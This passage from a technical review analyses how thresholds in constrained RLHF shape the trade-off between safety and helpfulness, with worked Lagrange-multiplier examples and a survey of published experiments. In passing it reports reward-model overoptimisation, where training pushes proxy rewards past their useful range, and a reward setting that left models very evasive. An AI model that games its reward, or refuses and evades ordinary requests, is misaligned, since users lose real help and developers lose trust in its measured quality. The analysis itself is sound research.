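Developers chose most of the thresholds described so far without reporting tests of other values. How much that matters depends on where the threshold lies. Suppose someone asks an assistant which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the model has three possible responses, with invented scores:

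| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Careful partial answer that names the products to keep apart | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Full answer that also explains the reactions and the amounts | 1 | 0 |

The reference model gives each of three responses a third of the time. The developer maximises safety, with a KL penalty, and requires average helpfulness to meet a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 changes nothing. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers average safety from 0.93 to 0.91, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 halves average safety, from 0.6 to 0.3.

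### The best policy for a given floor

This is the earlier version of constrained RLHF with a floor on helpfulness, where $s$ is the safety score and $r$ is the helpfulness score. We now write $J$ for the floor, which is measured on a scale with an arbitrary zero. We also write $\eta$ instead of the earlier $\beta$ for the strength of the KL penalty, which is 0.1 in the example.

We can add the constraint to the objective with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, so that training maximises the average of $s + \lambda(r - J)$ minus the KL penalty. For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy has an exact formula:

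$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big((s(x,y)+\lambda\, r(x,y))/\eta\big)}{Z_\lambda(x)}$$

Here $Z_\lambda(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, take the logarithm of the formula, solve it for $s + \lambda r$, and substitute the result into the objective. For every policy $\pi$ this gives

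$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[s+\lambda r] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\lambda)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$, so no policy does better than $\pi_\lambda$.

The formula starts from the reference model's probabilities and shifts them towards responses with a high combined score. With $\eta = 0.1$, if one response's combined score is 0.1 higher than another's, its odds against that response are multiplied by about 2.7.

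Suppose that for some $\lambda$ the average helpfulness of $\pi_\lambda$ is exactly $J$. Then $\pi_\lambda$ also solves the original problem. The extra term $\lambda(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - J)$ is zero for $\pi_\lambda$ and zero or positive for any other policy that meets the floor. If one of those policies had a better original objective than $\pi_\lambda$, it would therefore also have a better combined objective, which we have just ruled out.

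Huang and colleagues derived this result in 2024 for language models with safety constraints, and Latham and Moharrami use it with a floor. The result reduces a search over all possible policies to a search for one number, $\lambda$.

### Slack, binding and infeasible floors

Average helpfulness under $\pi_\lambda$ never falls as $\lambda$ rises, so we can start at $\lambda = 0$ and increase it until the policy meets the floor.

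Without any floor, the best policy in the example has an average helpfulness of 0.19 and an average safety of 0.97. Any floor below 0.19 is slack, meaning that the policy already meets it with room to spare. As with a slack cap on harm, the multiplier stays at zero, and moving the floor within this range has no effect.

The floor is binding when it is between 0.19 and 1. The best policy then has exactly the required helpfulness, so every increase in the floor changes the policy.

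A floor above 1 is infeasible because even a model that always gives the full answer can't reach it. An algorithm that raises $\lambda$ whenever helpfulness is too low would raise it forever. Latham and Moharrami cap $\lambda$, with a limit of 100 in their main experiment. In the example, a run with an infeasible floor would reach such a cap and produce a model that almost always gives the full answer, which has a safety of zero. A developer can rule this out beforehand by checking whether always choosing the most helpful response would meet the floor.

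A floor of exactly 1 is a special case. The policy that always gives the full answer meets it, but $\pi_\lambda$ only approaches that policy and never reaches it at any finite $\lambda$. Theorists therefore usually assume Slater's condition, which says that some policy clears the floor with room to spare. Latham and Moharrami use the size of that room, $\rho$, to limit how large the multiplier can be:

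$$\lambda \le \frac{\text{best objective without the floor} - \text{objective of the policy with room to spare}}{\rho}$$

If we use the policy that always gives the full answer, this limit is about 10 for a floor of 0.9 and about 103 for a floor of 0.99. The actual values of $\lambda$ are 3.2 and 4.1, so the limit shows that $\lambda$ is finite but is a poor estimate of its size.

### The multiplier as a price

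Let $V(J)$ be the best objective, safety minus the KL penalty, that any policy can reach with a floor of $J$. For a binding floor,

$$\frac{dV}{dJ} = -\lambda, \qquad \frac{d\lambda}{dJ} = \frac{\eta}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot\mid x)}(r(x,y))\big]}$$

The first equation follows from writing the best objective as $\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\lambda(x)] - \lambda J$. The derivative of this expression with respect to $\lambda$ is average helpfulness minus $J$, which is zero at the right $\lambda$. So a small rise in $J$ changes the best objective only through the $-\lambda J$ term.

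For the second equation, differentiating the formula for $\pi_\lambda$ shows that average helpfulness rises with $\lambda$ at a rate equal to the average variance of helpfulness divided by $\eta$. The reciprocal of this rate is the rise in $\lambda$ needed per additional point of helpfulness. A small increase in $\lambda$ is enough to favour the more helpful responses if the model's likely responses to a prompt differ a lot in helpfulness, but $\lambda$ has to rise much further if they are almost equally helpful.

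Chittepu and colleagues call the multiplier a "shadow price" in their version, which caps harm. With a floor on helpfulness, $\lambda$ measures the safety lost plus the increase in the KL penalty, per unit of added helpfulness, when the floor rises slightly. At a floor of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.27 in the example. About 0.14 of this is lost safety, because replacing a refusal with a partial answer loses 0.1 points of safety and gains 0.7 points of helpfulness. The other 0.13 is the extra KL penalty for moving further from the reference model. $\lambda$ also depends on the units, since doubling all the helpfulness scores would halve it.

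A developer can use $\lambda$ to estimate the effect of a threshold change only when the change is small. As the threshold rises, $\lambda$ rises too, so the old $\lambda$ underestimates how much the increase worsens the objective, and the new one overestimates it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), a theoretical paper on sequences of decisions under constraints, gives a related bound of $2\Delta\lambda$ on the difference in the best value between a threshold raised by $\Delta$ and one lowered by $\Delta$.

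### The bend at 0.7

Here are the best policies for several floors in the example. The last column is $d\lambda/dJ$, the rate at which $\lambda$ rises with the floor.

| Floor | $\lambda$ | Refusal | Partial answer | Full answer | Average safety | $d\lambda/dJ$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 0.97 | – |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 28.6% | 71.4% | 0.0% | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 0.74 | 1.5% | 98.4% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 14 |
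| 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% | 0.90 | 105 |
| 0.71 | 1.88 | 0.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0.87 | 34 |
| 0.8 | 2.77 | 0.0% | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0.60 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.23 | 0.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 0.30 | 5 |

Up to a floor of about 0.7, the model becomes more helpful by replacing refusals with partial answers, which lowers safety by about 0.14 points for each point of helpfulness gained. Once almost no refusals are left, the model can only become more helpful by replacing partial answers with full ones. This lowers safety by 0.9 points for a gain of 0.3 points in helpfulness, or 3 points of safety for each point of helpfulness.

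The multiplier $\lambda$ has to rise from its low value to its high one, and most of that rise happens when the floor is near 0.7. As the floor goes from 0.69 to 0.71, $\lambda$ increases from 0.74 to 1.88, but the model still gives the partial answer more than 96% of the time. Almost every response is equally helpful, so the variance in helpfulness is close to zero and even a large increase in $\lambda$ has little effect on the model's responses.

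A developer who uses a fixed weight on helpfulness, with no floor, would therefore get nearly the same model with any weight between 0.74 and 1.88. But raising the weight by about a sixth, from 2.77 to 3.23, doubles the share of full answers from a third to two thirds.

For a developer who sets a floor, the danger is just above the bend. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers safety by less than 0.02 points, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers safety by 0.3. A developer who had tried only the first increase might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the threshold hardly matters.

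The KL penalty makes $\lambda$ change more gradually as the floor rises. If we lower $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, $\lambda$ is 0.20 at a floor of 0.69 and 2.89 at 0.71, so nearly all of the increase happens between those two floors.

### Many prompts, one multiplier

A real model answers many kinds of prompts, and the same $\lambda$ applies to all of them. The variance in the formula is the variance among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. A prompt whose likely responses are all equally helpful adds nothing to that average.

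As $\lambda$ rises, the model first becomes more helpful on prompts where this reduces safety only a little, and later on prompts where it reduces safety more. For example, it might first stop refusing questions about kitchen knives, which are almost always harmless, and only much later start giving fuller answers about poisons. Raising the floor therefore mostly affects prompts where the safety lost per unit of extra helpfulness is close to the current $\lambda$.

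With many prompts, the bends occur at different rates of trade-off between helpfulness and safety, so the overall curve will usually be smoother than in the example. But the model can still run out of ways to be more helpful that add little risk. If it already answers all the harmless questions as well as it can, it can only meet a higher reward threshold by saying more in response to the risky ones.

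The effect of a threshold therefore also depends on the mix of prompts. If the developer adds easy, harmless questions on which the model can still improve, raising the threshold by the same amount reduces average safety less. The developer might see only a small drop in average safety even if the model's behaviour on some prompts changes completely.

### How errors in the scores affect the result

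Suppose the helpfulness model scores every response 0.02 points too low. A floor of 0.5 then has the same effect as a floor of 0.52 on the true scale, and the best objective drops by about 0.006. A floor of 0.9 has the same effect as a floor of 0.92, and the best objective drops by about 0.066, with nearly all of the drop in safety. The same error lowers the objective almost twelve times as much at the higher floor because $\lambda$ is almost twelve times as large.

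If the helpfulness scores are 0.02 too high, the model ends up 0.02 points less helpful than the developer required, whatever $\lambda$ is. The developer could raise the threshold to compensate, but the larger $\lambda$ is, the more this worsens the main training objective.

An error that affects only some responses also changes which ones the model prefers. The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ multiplies the helpfulness score by $\lambda/\eta$ inside an exponential. If the helpfulness model overrates one response by 0.02 and $\lambda$ stays fixed, that response's odds against any other rise by 6% when $\lambda$ is 0.27 and by 91% when $\lambda$ is 3.23.

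Latham and Moharrami prove a general version. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the largest error in the score that training maximises, here safety, and $\varepsilon_2$ the largest error in the score with the floor, here helpfulness. For any given $\lambda$, the errors change the best value of the combined objective by at most $\varepsilon_1 + \lambda\varepsilon_2$. If training solves the problem with the faulty scores exactly, the resulting policy falls short of the true best objective by at most

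$$\min\!\Big(2\varepsilon_1,\; \frac{\varepsilon_1^2}{2\eta}\Big) + \lambda\,\varepsilon_2$$

If both errors are 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the error in the safety score lowers the objective by at most 0.002, while the error in the helpfulness score can lower it by up to about 0.067 with a floor of 0.9. This is because a small error in the safety score leads training to a policy close to the best one, where small changes barely affect the objective, whereas an error in the helpfulness score moves the floor.

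The $\lambda$ in this bound is the value training reaches with the faulty scores, and near a bend it can be much larger than the correct value. Suppose the floor is 0.7 and the helpfulness model scores the partial answer 0.68 instead of 0.7, with no other errors. Partial answers alone no longer meet the floor, so the trained model has to give the full answer 6% of the time, up from 0.3%. The multiplier rises from 1.08 to 1.97, and average safety drops by more than 0.05, from 0.90 to 0.84.

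Huang and colleagues prove a similar theorem in which the loss in the objective depends only on errors in the maximised score, with no term for $\lambda$. The two results are compatible, because Huang and colleagues also assume that the truly best policy still meets the constraint under the faulty scores. That assumption fails in the example above, where the faulty scores make the truly best policy appear to have a helpfulness of 0.68, below the floor of 0.7. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the case in which a tight floor makes errors reduce the objective most.

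Their bounds also get weaker as the trained model moves away from the reference model, because the accuracy of the scores is measured on the reference model's responses. A response that the reference model almost never gives has little effect on the measured accuracy, but it may become common after training. A strict threshold often requires the trained model to move away from the reference model, but not always. In the cleaning-products example, the best policy for a floor of 0.9 is closer to the reference model than the best policy for 0.7, because it is more evenly split between two responses.

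### Why real training may not reach this optimum

The formulas describe the best possible policy, but a training run may produce a different one. Latham and Moharrami assume that the algorithm is given the frequency of each prompt and can compute averages and optimal policies exactly. They also assume that some policy scores above the floor and that the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. They note that exact calculation can be practical when each prompt has a short list of candidate responses, but is a substantial assumption when a model can write anything.

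An intermediate option is to estimate $\lambda$ from samples of the reference model's responses. When Huang and colleagues tried this with different amounts of data, their estimates stabilized at about 600 prompts for reasonably large safety margins. But the estimates were too high with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict margins. A likely reason is that a small sample contains few of the unusually safe responses that a strict margin requires, so $\lambda$ has to be larger to reach the margin with the responses available. A developer with a fixed budget may benefit more from sampling extra responses to each prompt than from adding prompts.

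Chittepu and colleagues, who use $\lambda$ to select among a frozen model's answers, tested whether their estimate of it is accurate. With one Llama and one Qwen model, each with 3 billion parameters, values below the estimate broke the limit on average harm. Values above it met the limit but gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the theory works for choosing among existing responses, a task that avoids the difficulties of changing a model's weights.

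The apparent effect of $\lambda$ depended on which model rated the responses. For the smaller Llama model, the estimated $\lambda$ was 0.6, and the researchers also tried 0 and 2. Based on scores from separate scoring models, a $\lambda$ of 0 led to very harmful responses, and raising it from 0.6 to 2 reduced helpfulness and only marginally improved safety. But ratings from GPT-4o-mini hardly changed across the three values. Across all the methods tested, GPT's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. The researchers conclude that GPT's ratings tend to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one measure of quality, so they would be poorly suited to detecting a trade-off between them.

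Training the model itself brings further problems. The policy now depends on billions of weights, and Li and colleagues point out that the optimisation problem is no longer concave in those weights, so gradient steps may not lead to the best policy. Most methods also take only a few steps on the policy before changing $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ changes before the policy has fully adapted to its previous value.

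Li and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses. Only the first response earns any reward, and the constraint limits that response to 30% of answers. The reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model itself, with $\lambda$ equal to 1. With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the standard method still kept oscillating. Their method, which adjusts each step using a prediction of the next one, settled.

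By contrast, Latham and Moharrami prove that a simple method starting from $\lambda = 0$ approaches the right value steadily, without overshooting, if its steps are small enough. The main difference is that their method computes the best policy exactly for each $\lambda$ before updating $\lambda$. So the oscillation in the toy problem comes from changing the policy and the multiplier together in large steps, not from the constraint alone. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose large steps for their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, to make the standard method unstable. Their results show that training can fail this way, but provide little evidence about how often it fails with more careful settings.

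Averaging over the run is a standard remedy in theory, but *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the policy parameters of a large model can't be averaged. The guarantee for Li and colleagues' method is also weaker for neural networks than for the idealised problem. The final model gets close to the best one the network can represent, with a gap that depends on the errors in each update.

Small steps have a drawback too, especially near a bend, because they can be too slow. Suppose the floor in the cleaning-products example is 0.71, and training has reached a helpfulness of 0.69 with $\lambda$ at 0.74. If each update adds 0.1 times the shortfall to $\lambda$, the first update adds 0.002 and later ones add less. Reaching 1.88 would take more than 560 updates, whereas Meta's training runs for Llama 2, which used no multiplier, lasted 200 to 400 iterations. A run that stopped early would leave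 the model slightly less helpful than the developer required, and slightly safer.

Latham and Moharrami ran into a similar problem in their experiment with pairs of existing responses. The basic step size from their theory, which accounts for the largest possible variance in helpfulness, would have been about 0.00002. They note that the actual variance can be much smaller, and they used a rule that allowed steps of up to 1. Their convergence theorem doesn't cover that rule, but the rule produced a policy that met the floor almost exactly.

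## What happened in experiments that moved the threshold?

Researchers have to try several values of a real threshold to find where it stops being slack and where it becomes infeasible. The experiments that did this used small models.

### A limit on harm, tightened step by step

Chittepu and colleagues tightened a limit on average harm until it went from slack to binding to infeasible. They had Llama-3.2-3B write 20 answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the answer's helpfulness score and $c$ is its harm score (lower means less harm). They recalculated $\lambda$ each time they tightened the limit.

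| Limit on average harm | $\lambda$ | Measured average harm |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

Tightening the limit from −2 to −3 changed nothing, because the most helpful answers already averaged −3.5. From −3.5 to −4.25, each step of 0.25 lowered measured harm by almost exactly 0.25. The next step multiplied $\lambda$ by ten and lowered harm by only 0.14. At −5, no way of choosing among the model's answers met the limit.

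The table has no helpfulness scores, but the old and new $\lambda$ give a lower and an upper bound on how much helpfulness minus the KL penalty fell at each step. The step from −3.75 to −4 lowered it by between 0.07 and 0.15 points, and the step from −4.25 to −4.5 lowered it by between 0.4 and 4.3. These bounds apply to the ideal policy, which picking the best of 20 answers only approximates.

Chittepu and colleagues ran this sweep to show that their choice of −4 was "principled rather than arbitrary". The sweep shows that −4 is binding and feasible, which makes −4 a better test of their method than −2 or −5, but it gives no reason to prefer −4 to −3.75. They set the limit at 0.8 for a Qwen model of the same size because its starting answers required a more permissive limit.

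Because the model was frozen, the only answers to choose from were those it already gave. A model trained against the same harm score might learn to give safer answers, so a limit of −5 could be feasible in training.

### Finding the point where more reward stops helping

A threshold can also guard against a faulty reward. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) looked for each reward's proxy point, the value at which real quality starts to suffer, and used it as the threshold.

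They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on DailyDialog, a collection of conversations between people. The model read a snippet of conversation and wrote the next utterance. It had two rewards:

- METEOR compares the words, synonyms and phrasing of the model's reply with those of the person's actual reply.
- The intent reward is 1 if the model's reply has the same purpose as the person's, such as asking a question, and 0 otherwise. A separate language model classifies the replies.

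Neither reward comes from human preferences, so the experiment tests the training method without any human feedback.

The researchers evaluated the model's replies with a score built from six other text measures instead of with human ratings. Three measure overlap with the person's reply, and three measure the variety and length of the model's replies. They scaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, averaged each group of three, and then averaged the two results.

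The researchers deliberately chose measures that would rise and then fall as either reward increased, and they say the score isn't meant to model human preferences. Because this choice guaranteed overoptimisation, the experiment can show only how well thresholds deal with it, not how often it happens.

To find the proxy points, they first trained on one reward at a time, without a KL penalty, and noted where the evaluation score peaked. But training on intent also changes the METEOR score, so the peak for intent may depend on the METEOR score at that point. They therefore pooled the measurements from all ten runs, fitted a surface that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards, and took its highest point. This joint estimate differed from the two separate ones. The thresholds in their main experiments were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

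The exact location of the peak is uncertain. The surface is a degree-10 polynomial in two variables, which can have 66 terms, and measurements taken close together in the same run are probably very similar. The researchers ignored parts of the surface with little data, a step they call "purely heuristic". The peak is also a prediction, since the runs may never have reached that pair of rewards.

### Moving the thresholds by 10%

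Moskovitz and colleagues tried several ways of using the proxy points. The two that worked best keep the model as close as possible to the original GPT-2. One requires each reward to reach or exceed its proxy point, and the other requires them to be equal. Both beat an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards, even though the researchers spent ten runs choosing its weights, the same number they used to find the proxy points.

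Requiring the rewards to equal their proxy points did slightly better by the end of training than treating those points only as minimums. This may be because the intent reward kept rising past its proxy point when it had only a minimum. A third version, which maximised the rewards with the proxy points as ceilings, did worse, and in an example run its rewards and multipliers swung back and forth.

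The researchers then lowered and raised the thresholds by 10%, using the version that requires equality. For the values above, the lower pair is about 0.43 and 0.21, and the higher pair is about 0.53 and 0.25.

With the lower thresholds, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off at a lower value. The model reached the easier targets sooner, and training then mainly kept it close to the original GPT-2. With the higher thresholds, training pushed the rewards past their useful range, and the model again did worse than with the proxy points.

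The training formula explains why thresholds that are too high cause trouble. The policy trains on

$$(2 - w_1 - w_2)\,A_{\text{KL}} + w_1 A_{\text{intent}} + w_2 A_{\text{METEOR}}$$

Each $A$ measures how much better a word is than the policy's average choice. For $A_{\text{KL}}$, "better" means closer to the original model. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are Lagrange multipliers mapped to the range −1 to 1. Each weight rises while its reward is below the threshold and falls while that reward is above it.

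If the model can't reach either threshold, both reward weights approach 1 and the weight on staying close to the original model approaches 0. Training then maximises the two rewards without a KL penalty, much like the earlier runs that produced overoptimisation. If the thresholds are too low, the reward weights can turn negative and training pulls the rewards back down.

The higher pair of thresholds may have been unreachable. The researchers' plot of the surface ends at about 0.52 for intent and 0.25 for METEOR, so their runs probably didn't score much higher. If so, the experiment compared good thresholds with unreachable ones, and thresholds only 2% too high might have done little damage. The test also moved both thresholds together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

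In another comparison, jointly estimated proxy points led to better results than separately estimated ones. This supports the idea that developers shouldn't set the threshold for one reward while ignoring the other. But the researchers tested both pairs on the same evaluation score they had used to find them. This favours the joint pair, which they had chosen to maximise that score. A different measure of quality might have peaked at other points.

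Another experiment extended training to three times the planned length, using three random seeds (repeat runs with different random numbers) instead of the usual five. The constrained method held up better than the weighted sum. This makes sense because fixed weights that work well for a short run can work badly for a long one, whereas a threshold continues to hold the reward in place.

### Searching for the thresholds during training

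Finding the proxy points took ten training runs of 128,000 steps each, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them within a single run. They used the Nelder–Mead method, which searches for a function's maximum without using its slope.

With two thresholds, the search keeps three candidate pairs, which form the corners of a triangle. The model trains until it reaches each pair, and the researchers measure its evaluation score there. The search then replaces the worst pair:

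1. It reflects the worst corner through the midpoint of the other two and tests the new pair.
2. If the new pair is the best so far, it tries going further in the same direction.
3. If the new pair is still poor, it tries one closer to the midpoint.
4. If that fails too, it shrinks the whole triangle towards the best corner.

These steps repeat until the triangle settles around a peak. The starting triangle mattered because random starting pairs often combined a very high METEOR threshold with a very low intent threshold, a combination the model couldn't reach. The researchers therefore started near the untrained model's scores. They also limited each pair to an eighth of the training budget. If the model hadn't reached the thresholds by then, they recorded its current evaluation score.

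The search took 256,000 steps and produced a model that did well. The alternative, ten runs to find the proxy points and one more to use them, takes about 1.4 million steps.

In one of the runs the researchers show, the search stopped at a local peak, although others found the highest one. They also point out that only a small range of threshold pairs was feasible, so the first triangle may already have contained a decent pair. With five rewards instead of two, the search would have to cover a much larger space.

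Another problem is that the search treats each pair's score as fixed, even though the model keeps training throughout and its score can depend on which pairs came before. If the search returns to within 5% of an earlier pair, it reuses the old score without testing again.

The search also has to check the true measure of quality repeatedly, which took only a quick calculation in this experiment. For a chat assistant, it could mean pausing training to ask people to rate answers, as the researchers suggest developers with enough resources might do.

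### A bend in the reward

A developer can also leave the reward without a hard limit and make it worth less above a threshold. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrowed such a rule from economics, where the first loaf of bread is worth much more to a hungry person than the tenth. They replace a reward $r$ with

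$$u(r) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{(r-\tau+1)^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma} & \text{if } r > \tau \\[2mm] k\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r \le \tau \end{cases}$$

Here $\tau$ is the threshold, $k$ is the slope below it, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the reward flattens above it. The top line becomes $\log(r-\tau+1)$ when $\gamma = 1$ and is linear in $r$ when $\gamma = 0$.

The researchers preferred $\tau = 0$, $k = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. With these values, improving an answer's score from −2 to −1 adds 2 points of transformed reward, but improving it from 2 to 3 adds only 0.29. Training therefore concentrates on improving bad answers rather than good ones.

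In one experiment, researchers trained Gemma 2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on two rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. They transformed only the harmlessness reward before adding the two together. A larger Gemma model then compared the answers with those of a baseline trained on the plain sum of the two rewards.

Excluding ties, the judge preferred the new model in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties, so the new model won about 34% of all harmlessness comparisons and lost 11%. If each tie counts as half a win, its harmlessness score is 61%.

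The researchers chose this setting from a grid of 24, so we can see what happened when they changed each part. In the table, ties count as half a win, and 50% means no difference from the baseline.

| $\tau$ | $k$ | $\gamma$ | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (preferred setting) | 2 | 1 | 61% | 52% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 57% | 27% |
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 57% | 59% |
| −10 | 2 | 1 | 57% | 55% |
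| −1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 62% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 54% | 17% |

Removing the steeper slope below the threshold, by lowering $k$ from 2 to 1, cut the helpfulness score to 27%. The researchers looked at the answers and found them very evasive. Removing the curvature above the threshold had much less effect. Raising the threshold from 0 to 5 reduced helpfulness the most and didn't make the model more harmless.

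The evasiveness is hard to explain. With $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, an extra point of harmlessness is never worth more than in the baseline, and above the threshold it is worth less. That should make the model less evasive than the baseline. The researchers say the steeper slope matters because it penalises very harmful answers, but this doesn't explain why a weaker penalty would lead to more evasion.

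Some of these differences may come from variation between training runs. In the grid's settings with $k = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, the formula reduces to $r - \tau$, which only adds a constant to every reward and can't change which policy is best. Yet with $\tau = -1$, where the constant is 1, the helpfulness score was 63% instead of 50%.

In other runs, the researchers transformed the helpfulness reward instead. In one, they only added 3 to every helpfulness score. Excluding ties, the judge preferred that model in 75% of the harmlessness comparisons and 52% of the helpfulness comparisons, the same as in the main result.

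So the 75% figure is weak evidence for the transformation. A constant can affect real training, for instance while the algorithm is still learning what reward to expect, but that effect is unrelated to diminishing returns. The standard errors of about one percentage point account for the limited number of test prompts but not for differences between training runs.

The drops in helpfulness to 27% and 17% are larger than any change that adding a constant produced, so they are more likely to be real. But they don't show a consistent effect of the threshold. With $\gamma = 1$, raising $\tau$ from 0 to 5 raised helpfulness from 27% to 57% when the slope $k$ was 1, lowered it from 52% to 17% when $k$ was 2, and barely changed it when $k$ was 3. Testing only one slope could therefore mislead a developer about the effect of a higher threshold.

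### Thresholds applied while the model writes

If the threshold applies when the model answers, a developer can change it without retraining. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents one such method, SITAlign, based on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one.

SITAlign generates an answer one token, or piece of a word, at a time. For each of ten candidate tokens, it uses sampled continuations to estimate how helpful and how harmless the finished answer would be. It then calculates a Lagrange multiplier and favours tokens that lead to helpful answers while keeping expected harmlessness above the threshold. An exact calculation at every token would be too slow, so the method uses an approximate formula.

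In principle, this makes the threshold stricter than a limit on the average over all prompts, but an individual answer can still fall below it because of the approximations.

To choose the harmlessness threshold, the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. They scored the answers with a reward model and asked GPT-4 whether each one was harmless. Scores ranged from −36 to 0. GPT-4 classified over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher as harmless, so the researchers set the threshold at −12. Like Meta's check of its 0.15 threshold, this test gives the number a meaning that doesn't depend on where zero falls on the scale.

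In the main experiments, the standard was a win-tie rate of 50%, meaning that GPT-4 judged SITAlign's answers at least as harmless as the baseline model's half the time. A threshold of −12 met this standard. The standard is not very demanding, since SITAlign's answers could be less harmless in the other half of the comparisons. The 90% figure describes individual answers that score at least −12, whereas the method only keeps the expected score above that level.

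As the researchers raised the threshold, the win-tie rate for harmlessness increased slightly and then levelled off, while the rate for helpfulness fell. They reported the same pattern when they repeated the test with humour in place of harmlessness.

They conclude that the score only needs to reach a certain threshold. That may be right, but the levelling off could have other causes. GPT-4 may have been unable to tell safe answers from even safer ones, or the method may have been unable to raise the score further with only ten candidate tokens. Either way, raising the threshold beyond that point made the answers less helpful with no measured gain in harmlessness.

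SITAlign's win-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of an earlier method that uses a weighted sum of helpfulness and harmlessness, but the earlier method did better on harmlessness. A smaller weight on harmlessness might have produced the same trade-off as SITAlign, so the comparison doesn't show that thresholds work better than weights.

### How threshold changes compare with weight changes

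As described earlier, Dai and colleagues varied a weight instead of a threshold, and models trained with extreme weights did better on one goal but worse on the other. Since their largest weight was 10,000 times the smallest, we can't infer much from their results about small changes.

In the sweep by Chittepu and colleagues, equal steps in the limit between −3.5 and −4.5 each required the weight $\lambda$ to grow by a factor of about two to ten, so a developer choosing from a list of weights could easily skip several useful levels of harm. Setting a limit gives more direct control over the result, as long as the harm score is reliable.

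It is less clear whether changing the multiplier during training leads to a better model than fixing it at the same final value from the start. Dai and colleagues argue that a changing multiplier can respond quickly when the model becomes more harmful. Moskovitz and colleagues add that fixing the multiplier at its optimal value from the start doesn't guarantee that training will find the right policy.

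The tablet example from the first section shows how this can happen. Without a KL penalty, a weight of 1/3 gives the explanation and the confident instruction the same combined score, so training could end with any mixture of the two, including one that breaks the limit on harm. Adding a KL penalty leaves only one best policy for each weight, so a changing multiplier can have an advantage only if training fails to reach that policy, which is quite possible in practice.

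Here are the main results together:

| Source | Model | What changed | Effect on helpfulness or quality | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chittepu and colleagues | Llama, 3 billion parameters, frozen | Harm limit from −2 to −5 | Not reported in the sweep | Average harm from −3.50 to −4.52; no solution at −5 |
| Moskovitz and colleagues | GPT-2 | Both thresholds 10% lower or higher | Lower evaluation score in both directions | Not measured |
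| Maura-Rivero and colleagues | Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Harmlessness threshold from −10 to 5, with $k=2$ and $\gamma=1$ | Helpfulness score between 17% and 62% | Harmlessness score between 50% and 61% |
| *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* | Zephyr, 7 billion parameters | Harmlessness threshold raised | Helpfulness fell | Harmlessness rose slightly, then levelled off |
| Dai and colleagues | Alpaca, 7 billion parameters | Fixed weight from 0.01 to 100 | Suffered when the weight on harm was large | Suffered when the weight on harm was small |

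No model in the table has more than 7 billion parameters, and the current leading models are far more capable. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect their transformation to work at any size but say future research needs to check this. A larger model may be able to give safe, useful answers where a small one can only refuse, which would move the point where a stricter threshold starts to hurt. It may also be better at finding errors in the reward, which would move the proxy point.

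Only Moskovitz and colleagues report repeating their threshold comparison with several random seeds, so their results are the most reliable evidence on whether a 10% change matters, even though their model is the oldest and their measure of quality is the furthest from human judgement.

Every experiment in the table also depends on automatic scores or an LLM judge. A poor judge can hide the effect of a threshold, as GPT-4o-mini did when Chittepu and colleagues varied $\lambda$.

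## How much does the definition of helpfulness change the trained model?

A helpfulness threshold is applied to scores that depend on what the raters thought they were judging, so changing the definition of helpfulness can change the trained model even if every threshold stays the same. In some experiments the definition made a large difference, while in others the training method or the treatment of disagreement between raters mattered more.

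### What developers asked raters to judge

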